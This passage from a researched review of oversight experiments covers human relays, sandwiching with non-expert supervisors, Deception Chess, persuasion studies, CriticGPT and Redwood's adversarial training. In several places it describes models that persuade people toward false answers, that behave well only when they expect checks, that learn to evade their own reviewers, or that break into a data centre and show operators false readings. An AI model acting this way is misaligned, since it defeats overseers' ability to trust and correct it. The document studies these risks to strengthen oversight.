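| 10 | 59,049 | 9,840 | 14,760 |

Volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on the 40 relay problems, which would have been enough time to complete one four-level tree but not a five-level one.

Developers who use amplification don't have to run the whole tree, because after each round they train a model that can do the work of a small tree. Each round adds a level, so ten rounds approximate the ten-level tree. People can't be trained this way, so an all-human test has to run every step. It also leaves out the training, in which a model might learn the combined answers badly.

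### The dispute over dividing problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, argued in 2022 that the relay's outcome was predictable, because companies had long been running the same test. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view.

People divide physical production well on assembly lines, but in Wentworth's experience, anyone who has done intellectual work at a company of more than a dozen people knows that it divides badly. Amplification relies on models that imitate people, so he expected it to inherit the same problems. Good intentions would not prevent this, since most people in real bureaucracies already mean well. He added that an alignment technique has to divide nearly all the problems it meets, including the sub-problems, because a single one that people can't divide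 may spoil the whole answer.

Wentworth thought that a very large tree could be worse than a small one. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and send an urgent message up to whoever asked it. If the message is persuasive, the people above will pass it on whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more of these competing messages, so the one that reaches the top is more persuasive.

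His account of the relay came from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem alone. The published write-up is more mixed. For one problem, it shows three attempts in which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Some commenters replied that companies are a poor comparison, because economists' explanations of why firms are inefficient depend on employees wanting different things, and copies of one model would share a goal. Wentworth answered that startups of about 20 people, where hardly anyone was competing for credit, had plenty of coordination problems too. He was more receptive to the point that developers can put a great deal of effort into working out how to split questions, and every copy of the model will then know the method, while a company has to teach each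 employee. This seems to be the best of the replies, because most relay players took only a few turns and had little chance to develop a shared method. Wentworth said that if so much depends on the method, researchers should make testing it on people a high priority.

The commenters also argued that small trees test little. With two sub-questions per question, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth objected that bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost anything by supposing the trend reverses at some enormous size. He is right that the size of the tree is no reason for optimism, but one can still infer little about such a large tree from a chain of seven people.

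Before anybody had played a relay, one commenter predicted that a harder problem would take more than 250 hours and 1,500 players, but was still more hopeful about amplification than Wentworth was. If people who expect the technique to work and people who expect it to fail both predict that the relay will go badly, a bad result can't do much to settle their disagreement.

Another defence is that Ought, according to a participant in a related discussion, looked for tests whose success would support a case for safety, not for tests whose failure would show that factored cognition does not work. That is why it talked about tasks as ambitious as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with people who had not read the book. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such a test fails with probability 0.90 if amplification will eventually work and 0.95 if it won't. Someone who starts with even odds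 would give amplification a 0.49 probability of working after a failure and 0.67 after a success. Success is therefore the more informative result here, whereas failure was more informative in the all-human debates with weak liars.

However, if this defence excuses every failure at the sizes researchers can test, human tests can support the technique but hardly ever refute it. A fairer test would be whether accuracy rises as a tree gets deeper, when each person reads the same amount and has had time to practise. Ought wanted to show that it does, and if accuracy had consistently failed to improve from one level to the next, that would have been evidence against factored cognition, even in small trees.

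The relay's players solved four problems, so programmers can sometimes divide an unfamiliar problem using only shared notes and code. The 41-player chain shows only that adding players does not guarantee success. It does not rule out that practised teams would succeed, or that a tree would work where a chain did not. The relay did expose two obstacles that extra players may not remove: notes that take a whole turn to read, and errors too hard to find within one. A model that reads ten pages in seconds would spend much less of its turn catching up, though it might still miss the errors.

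### Models doing the steps

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, gave the small steps to a model. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to summarise books, mostly novels of over 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People compared the model's summaries for each step without reading the book, which would have made each comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

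Wu and colleagues had people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate the summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any individual step, because errors in lower-level summaries carried over into higher-level ones.

The model made the same kind of mistake as Ought's judges. Given only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, it summarized the request as a marriage proposal, although the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A resentment that builds through many small details could also be lost, since each detail is too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues concede that "task decomposition could be fundamentally limiting". Later models can read a novel without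 splitting it up, but a human supervisor still can't read everything and needs some way to divide the checking.

Ought moved on to language models. In September 2022, it published a tutorial and a software library for writing programs that call one at each small step. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on AI agents that outsource tasks to one another, still listed the spread of errors from one subtask to the next as a key challenge.

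Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that errors need not spread. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models asked for a full solution had failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate model call for each move, giving the model only the information that move required. They repeated each call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other, and discarded badly formatted replies, which they took as a sign of faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly using fairly small models.

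If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For *p* = 0.99, this formula gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
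| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The relay had nothing like this. If several players had written each piece of code independently and compared the results, they might have caught the bug that 41 people had failed to overcome.

Voting helps only when the calls are independent and a correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. It amplifies shared misunderstandings. If 60% of calls mistook the dance for a marriage proposal, a vote with *k* = 4 would choose that wrong answer 84% of the time. Ought's judges had a similar problem, because they tended to believe false claims.

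The work with models supports one of the human results and qualifies another. Models go wrong on steps cut off from their context in much the same way as people did, but long chains of steps can succeed when each step is self-contained and easy to get right. However, the rules of the Towers of Hanoi supply the steps in advance, just as a fixed procedure divided the books. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division by itself, the part of the work that the relay players found hardest.

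## Non-experts supervising models that know more than they do

Sandwiching uses a real model, and the stand-in is the person who supervises it, whereas in a relay or an all-human debate people take the place of a model. For example, someone with no medical training might supervise a model's medical advice, standing in for a future doctor whose model knows more than any doctor.

### Cotra's proposal

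Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies, so it seemed able to give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained only to continue text plausibly, so when somebody described a symptom, it might produce what a random internet user would have written next. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

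Developers could have doctors write good answers and train the model on those, but this works only while some doctors know more than the model. Cotra therefore suggested choosing a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. Without help or data from the experts, the non-experts try to make the model perform as well as it would if the experts had trained it.

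In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to match the result. In another, people who know only one of two languages supervise a translator. Cotra expected such supervisors to need help, which might come from other models explaining technical terms or from many people sharing the work. Sandwiching is therefore a way to test techniques such as debate and amplification, rather than a technique itself.

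A project of this kind needs an independent measure of success, a model that can outperform its supervisors, and a technique to try. It also needs a task on which simple methods, such as training on the supervisors' ratings, do badly enough to leave room for improvement. Ideally, a larger model would do no better with those methods, because the shortfall would then come from how people use the model rather than from its capabilities.

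Cotra wanted tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, for which nobody can write down a rule that scores the result. The board game Go is unsuitable, even though AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any person, because the rules determine who won. Its developers therefore never had to rely on anyone's judgment of its moves.

### Criticism of the proposal

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, who were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was more favourable than Cotra had expected, but he thought the main problem was that nobody knew what was going on inside GPT-3. He had more hope for research that would find the model's medical knowledge and get the model to apply it than for new ways of applying pressure from outside. Sandwiching seemed to him a different and in some ways more ambitious project. Cotra replied that there was room for both. She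 had emphasised sandwiching because the problem is concrete and researchers can easily tell whether they have made progress.

Yudkowsky did see a use for experiments with non-expert supervisors. A capable system that searches for answers people will approve of may find answers that fool them. Researchers could test ways to prevent this on people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check the results. He added that this check works only if researchers don't test too many methods or use too capable a system. If they test enough methods, one will eventually pass because its errors happen to escape the checkers too.

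Hubinger worried that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of wasted engineering specific to medicine, and he would have preferred that people work directly on making its answers truthful. Cotra answered that she cared about usefulness only as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough task, and that a project aimed at "honesty" might end up correcting mistakes people could easily notice. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still expected a lot of useless product work.

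Another critic thought people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. An owner who is also a legal expert will usually end up with a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. The comparison is a good reason to expect difficulty, but a supervisor can do things to a model that a client can't do to a lawyer, such as erasing its memory of the conversation and asking the same question again.

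### Ten people and a chat assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experiment. In the full design, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs well, and then experts evaluate it. The non-experts may not use any expert help, including existing written material. If a technique fails, the researchers revise it and start again. They hope to find techniques that work on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct the supervisors of a system that surpasses every expert.

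The experiment itself was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which come largely from practice exams and often require specialised knowledge. The other used questions about stories from QuALITY. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a whole story, while the model received the full text.

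Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones without it. They could press a button to clear the model's memory of the conversation. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task, because those two did far better alone than the others (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on the stories) and also outscored the model. Someone who outscores the model can't represent a supervisor who knows less than it does. But excluding such people also makes it harder to notice when the model doesn't help.

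| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

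A person using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best result on each task. The comparison with experts is rougher, because the expert score for MMLU, 90%, is what the test's creators assumed a committee of experts would get, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had unlimited time.

Participants worked out their own methods. On the exam questions, several found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a false answer would not influence them. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between, to see whether its replies were consistent. With the stories, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and check it against the text.

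They still accepted some confident falsehoods. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method is not good enough for high-stakes use.

They also departed from the full design by showing participants the correct answer after every question. Future supervisors won't have this feedback and will have to decide for themselves when a method has become reliable. The participants probably learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work.

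### Complementary knowledge

A person working with the model could have scored higher than the model alone without noticing any of its mistakes. On the exam questions, the model asked directly was exactly as accurate as the average person. If people and the model got different questions right, people could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy would take them. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers for certain and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, that person scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2% means that *k* is about 0.43. If the person defers to the model on everything else, and the model is right with probability *m* on any question, the pair's accuracy is

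*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

With *m* = 0.572, the formula gives 75.6% for MMLU, and the participants scored 75.4%. For the stories, it gives 72.0%, nearly five points below the actual 76.8%. The close match on MMLU is partly luck, because people are rarely either completely certain or completely ignorant, and questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. But the participants did no better on MMLU than one would expect from people who never evaluated an argument.

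The formula also implies that the pair's advantage over the model alone, *k*(1 − *m*), shrinks as models improve. With *k* = 0.43, the advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, 11 points at 75% and 2 points at 95%. These figures assume that the person is as likely to know an answer the model lacks as any other answer. If the model knows everything the person knows, the advantage is zero, however many questions the model gets wrong.

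*Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of Bowman's data that supports this explanation for MMLU. Participants whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model produced right answers, one might expect the opposite. However, people probably ask more about hard questions and get more of those wrong, so the pattern does not show that questioning was useless.

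On the stories, the number of messages made no difference. People seem to have helped there by reading more carefully than the models of 2022. In one conversation, the model suggested an answer and was asked for evidence. The person noticed that the passage it produced supported a different answer. This is real supervision of a particular answer, but it works only if the person is better than the model at the relevant skill.

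In an online discussion of the experiment, one critic was for these reasons unimpressed that people using the model had beaten the model alone. The critic gave more weight to their having beaten people without the model, since they had got knowledge out of it that they did not have themselves. But the critic suspected that even this might not last, because the right prompt or training can make a model answer like the experts whose correct answers appear in many of the texts it learns from, and there are no texts by experts who surpass all humans. Bowman and colleagues make a related point about their own tasks, noting that the model had some training for multiple-choice questions because these are common on the web.

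Another participant defended the experiment, arguing that the purpose of an AI assistant is to make people better supervisors and that better assistants should help them more. The critic asked in what sense people and AI systems would still complement each other once the systems were better at everything. The contract example partly answers this, because clients know best what they want, however good their lawyer is. But exam questions do not test that kind of knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether people could use it to supervise a system that surpasses them at everything else.

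### Questions that the supervisors could not answer

*Confirmation bias* used subjects in which participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options. In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. They also gave participants the questioning strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful.

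The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always adopting its answer.

The reason becomes clear from counting the two ways in which a person can depart from the model. Of the 192 questions on which the model's direct answer was wrong, participants got 72 right. Of the 576 on which it was right, they got about 100 wrong. Let *c* be the share of the model's wrong answers that a supervisor corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the supervisor rejects. On questions with two options, the final accuracy is

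*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is higher than *m* only if *c*/*r* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). In the study, *c* was about 0.38 and *r* about 0.18, so the ratio was 2.1.

| Accuracy of the model alone | Ratio *c*/*r* needed to improve on it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The same supervisors would have improved on a model that was right 60% of the time. As models get better, supervisors have to become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones just to avoid lowering accuracy. A developer may still accept some loss of accuracy if the supervisors catch the few errors that would be disastrous, but then the experiment has to measure those errors separately.

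Not all of the 72 corrections came from good supervision. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or did both. Those 40 are about a fifth of the questions the model had originally got wrong. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions will not work against a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deception.

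Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests showed no overall benefit, but in a later analysis, people who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. This is weak evidence for debate, because the researchers had not planned that comparison.

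### More time and a web search

In their second study, the researchers gave people much better conditions. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, then had about 20 minutes to research online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

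Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so the help may have been poor. More worryingly, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any part of the explanation may have strengthened people's belief in its conclusion. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

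Ten more people answered the questions using web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this pattern is what one would expect if most people adopt a model's answer after seeing it. Their scores would then cluster around the model's, and some people would do worse than they would have on their own.

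Other kinds of collaboration between people and AI systems show a similar pattern. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that a person and an AI system together usually did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was stronger. Sandwiching deliberately pairs people with a stronger system.

As of July 2025, the researchers knew of no public experiment in which an oversight technique helped human judges more than reading the answer a leading model had chosen. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were old by then, and stronger assistants might write better research suggestions. But a stronger model would also be right more often, so its supervisors would need a higher ratio of good corrections to bad ones.

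Harder work has not made supervision easier either, as the lay judges' many mistakes in the 2026 debates about unfamiliar technology showed.

### Fewer experts above the model

Sandwiching also requires experts who outperform the model, and they lose that advantage as models improve. In 2022, experts' estimated scores were more than 20 points above the model's best results, so an expert who disagreed with the model was usually right. Once a model is as good as the experts, researchers can't tell from a disagreement which of them is wrong, and may record a supervisor's success as a failure or a failure as a success.

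One response is to write harder questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that skilled people from other fields mostly get wrong, even with a web search. It suited sandwiching while specialists did better than models, but leading models now outscore specialists in their own fields. The answer key is still usable where it is correct, but there is no longer a group of people who could reliably evaluate the model's work on a similar question without a key. New questions also take a lot of expert work. For *Confirmation bias*, experts had to write or adapt the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text, and then verify them.

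Researchers can also weaken the supervisors by giving them less time or information, as Bowman's five-minute limit did. This works with a model of any ability, provided that somebody with full access can still establish the answer. But the supervisors then lack information rather than ability, as in the debates about stories hidden from the judge. Other experiments use a weak model as the supervisor, so that many other models are more capable than it is.

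Another option is to use tasks that can be graded without expert opinion, such as writing programs that must pass tests. Experimenters can withhold the test results from the supervisors and use them as ground truth, even if the model is better than every programmer. However, Cotra had excluded such tasks because developers can train a model directly on the results. A technique that works on these tasks might fail for medical or policy advice, where there may be no way to check the advice except a supervisor's judgment.

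Cotra thought researchers might be able to do most of the necessary work while sandwiching was still possible. If the same technique worked in several fields, and for supervisors at several levels of ability, she saw no particular reason for it to stop working when models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Yudkowsky replied that researchers should list the conditions that held in their experiments and might be necessary for success. For instance, the model may have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or may not have anticipated that experts would check its answers.

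Cotra's argument is reasonable for a small step past the experts, because a model gains little in any one step. But some of Yudkowsky's conditions could fail abruptly. A model that can tell when experts will check its work could behave well only then, and the first model able to tell might be only slightly more capable than the last one tested. Evidence for the small step would have to come from testing the same model with supervisors at several levels of expertise, to see whether a technique helps as much when the gap between supervisor and model is wide as when it is narrow. Neither Bowman's experiment nor the two later studies set out to do this, and it is possible only in fields where some people still know more than the model.

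## People as dishonest advisers, critics and adversaries

An experiment on supervision needs lies and mistakes for the supervisor to catch. Early language models could not deceive people skilfully or make subtle errors on request, so researchers had people do this instead. For example, they assigned human debaters to argue for the false answer. In other projects, people gave bad chess advice, planted bugs in code and searched for failures in a safety filter.

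### Chess advice from liars

In 2023, users of LessWrong played two games of Deception Chess to find out whether people could get useful help with alignment research from AI systems that know more than they do and may be lying. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer opponent. One adviser wanted the player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player did not know which was which. Ideally, the opponent would always beat the unaided player and always lose to the advisers, so that the player could win only by following good advice.

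Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The advised player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900, the advisers 1,500 to 1,600, and the program, Komodo 12, 1,200 to 1,300. By the usual rating formula, a player 400 points below an opponent can expect a score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>400/400</sup>) = 1/11

or about 9%, while an adviser 300 points above the same opponent can expect about 85%. Alex won after two and a half hours of discussion in a group chat.

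That isn't good evidence that the honest advice got through, because the ratings were guesses and Komodo played badly, giving away material in the opening and collapsing after move 25. One of the liars, aphyer, had planned to win Alex's trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray him later, but the game ended before aphyer had a real chance.

After the game, the players used a chess engine to check moves that none of them had judged reliably. At move 21, Zane favoured an aggressive queen move. Aphyer privately agreed that it was best, but talked Alex out of it by making up a risk that the queen would be trapped. The engine showed that the risk was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game. Without the engine, the players would have counted this as a successful deception.

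Alex mostly judged the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. He won even though he wrongly thought, with 70% confidence, that aphyer was the honest adviser. In the second game, a beginner with three advisers lost to a program. Short of time, he followed one liar's advice to take a rook, which left his queen undefended. He did so even though the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible mistake and, as he said afterwards, he had been sure this liar was lying.

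The gap in skill was wider in the second game. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for the honest one to justify good moves. The beginner also misread chess notation. Some readers thought this spoiled the test, while others replied that people overseeing advanced AI will be confused too, and that honest advisers should have to deal with that confusion.

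The organiser completed only these two games, which differed in players, opponent and skill gap, so they can't show how often liars succeed. Like deceptive AI systems, the human advisers knew more than the person they advised and could hide a few lies among many truths. However, they weren't skilled enough to know which lies would do damage. Letting them consult an engine would have fixed that, but they would then have been recommending moves without understanding the reasons for them.

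### Paid persuaders against a model

Aphyer concluded that deceiving people in this way is very hard, and that it may be one of the last things at which AI systems surpass humans. A later experiment makes that look doubtful, at least for short conversations. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest worked alone. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

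| Persuader | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Each question had only two options, so quiz takers who rejected the wrong answer chose the right one. They were right about 65% of the time when a person tried to mislead them and 54% of the time when Claude did. An experimenter who used paid people to stand in for this model would have underestimated the harm of its lies by about ten percentage points, but the benefit of its honest advice by only three or four. This difference may be partly because quiz takers already knew many of the right answers, which left little room for honest advice to help.

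The human persuaders were ordinary online workers who were not allowed to look anything up, so practised liars might have matched Claude. Claude's influence also declined over repeated interactions, while people's did not, and a longer test might therefore show a smaller difference.

Human liars may also give themselves away differently from models. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studies models playing Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles. It takes its candidate signs of lying partly from research on people, but cautions that this research does not validate these signs as measures of deception by models.

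### Bugs planted in code

Experimenters can easily label lies because they assign them, but mistakes are harder to label, since nobody can score a reviewer on finding an error that nobody knows about. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To create known mistakes, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as though they had found it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

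The contractors planted bugs in code that a model had written, and the team knew where the bugs were. But these bugs had different causes from a model's own mistakes. Someone who plants a bug usually understands the program and breaks it in one place, whereas a model may misunderstand the task and make errors throughout. In OpenAI's announcement, McAleese and Trębacz say that their work covers errors a critic can point out in one place, but that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

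The team could test this stand-in because it also had examples of ChatGPT's own mistakes. Some came from ordinary training data, where an earlier reviewer had noticed a clear problem. In a separate experiment, the team sampled many solutions to hard competition problems and used automatic tests to find the ones that failed.

| Errors | Who made them | How the team knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
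| Planted | Contractors | They described each bug | Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's over 80% of the time |
| Already noticed | ChatGPT | An earlier reviewer reported them | Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time |
| In competition code | ChatGPT | The code failed its tests | An early critic gave people no significant help |

The fall from over 80% to 63% is partly due to CriticGPT's training. Most of its training data contained planted bugs, and its basic version learned not to mention many types of error that were less common among those bugs. That version could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes, although ChatGPT had also received more training.

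The difference between the two percentages also depends on which bugs were chosen, so it doesn't measure how poorly planted bugs imitate natural ones. A person had already noticed every natural bug in the second set, which made the human reviewers look better. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for the reviewers to find, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

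Planting bugs still improved the critics. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automatic evaluations by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. Imperfect imitations can thus be useful for training even when they make test results look too good.

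For oversight, the most important errors are the ones that models make and people miss. The team looked for such errors in ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The comparison is skewed in CriticGPT's favour, since the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, and a persuasive critique may have led some contractors to mark down a good answer. Still, it suggests that CriticGPT found naturally occurring errors that one person had overlooked.

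The competition problems were a harder test. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, without running either. The errors were the model's own and people struggled to find them, which is close to the situation that planted bugs are meant to imitate. The critic did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it had too little computing power for the task, because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but used only one critique of each. They did not test a critic with much more computation, so the result may reflect the limits of that critic more than those of model critics generally.

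### Human and model errors in later code review

OpenAI later tested a more capable reviewer that, unlike CriticGPT, could read a whole codebase and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well it found known issues in code written by people and in code written by Codex, OpenAI's programming system. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in the human-written code, and the difference grew when it had less computation.

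In everyday use, 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes led the author to alter the code, compared with 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. That is reasonable for the comments it made, but neither percentage counts the errors it missed. The test with known issues does count missed errors, but only ones that people had already identified.

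The human errors in this comparison were ordinary mistakes, so it does not directly test planted bugs, but it does show that testing a reviewer on human errors can overestimate how well it catches a model's. When the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it might also learn to avoid its own checks, and human bugs cannot be used to test for this. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this but say they have no clean way to measure it. McAleese and colleagues had earlier proposed training models to plant the bugs, which should make the errors more like those that models make by accident.

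### Contractors searching for failures

*Adversarial training* means looking for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. It is meant for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic and might be too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The finished technique needs an adversary that can search far more widely than people can. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried and failed to train a language model for this role, so contractors did most of the searching.

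Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used fictional injuries as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. A program continued short pieces of fiction, and a filter had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for continuations that the filter wrongly accepted, and the team retrained it on what they found. In a later round, the contractors had software to help them.

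| Measure | Original filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary samples | 2 | 2 |

Search times had doubled, but a few months later, in September 2022, Redwood wrote that its original announcement had been too positive. Ziegler (2022) explains in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had wanted a filter in which it could find no failures, and had fallen well short. After the paper appeared, a colleague needed only about 40 minutes to produce an example of a flagrant injury that the final filter accepted.

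Most of the contractors' examples only hinted at an injury. The team had told them to make the filter as confident as possible that an injurious text was safe, and ambiguous injuries were the easiest way to do that. Many contractors also found a simple tactic and kept using it. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter recognising telltale signs of their examples. If so, the longer search times show how well the filter resisted those contractors, but are weak evidence of how well it would resist an adversary with other methods.

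Ziegler writes that adversarial training did not reduce the rate of random failures, but two failures on ordinary samples are too few to establish that. If the training had halved the expected number of failures from two to one, the team would still have had about a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

People were good substitutes in that they could write anything they liked and judge whether it described an injury, which no automatic check could do reliably. But they lacked speed and variety. At 26 minutes per failure, finding a thousand new ones would take more than 430 hours, and Ziegler thought the team should have retrained the filter far more often, on many small batches of new examples. Redwood next turned to simpler tasks that a computer could check, giving up some realism for faster experiments.

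As in debates with weak human liars, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Adversarial training may still work despite the failures here, since Ziegler attributes much of the disappointment to avoidable choices, such as small models and infrequent retraining.

The filter was also an imperfect stand-in for a dangerous system. It often failed because it did not recognise that a passage described an injury, and using a larger model might have fixed that without the team learning much about alignment. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and showing the operators false readings. A system capable of that would know what it was doing, so an adversary would have to find the situations in which it chose to do it.

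## Models standing in for human supervisors

People are slow at judging as well as at searching for failures. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each session took a judge about 11 minutes. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. At 11 minutes each, 75,000 judgments would take one person about 13,750 hours, or seven years of full-time work. Many researchers therefore use a model in place of the human supervisor. This model is usually weaker than the models it supervises, so that the gap between them resembles the gap between a person and an AGI-level system.

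The weaker model can act as a judge that reads a debate between stronger models and chooses an answer, and experimenters measure the judge's accuracy. The weaker model can also act as a teacher that labels training examples for a stronger model, and experimenters measure the stronger model's accuracy on new examples. The teacher gets no help with its labels, so this second design tests whether a strong model can learn the right thing from a supervisor that is often wrong.

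### Training on a weaker model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models. They found that the strong model, or *student*, usually became more accurate than its supervisor, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

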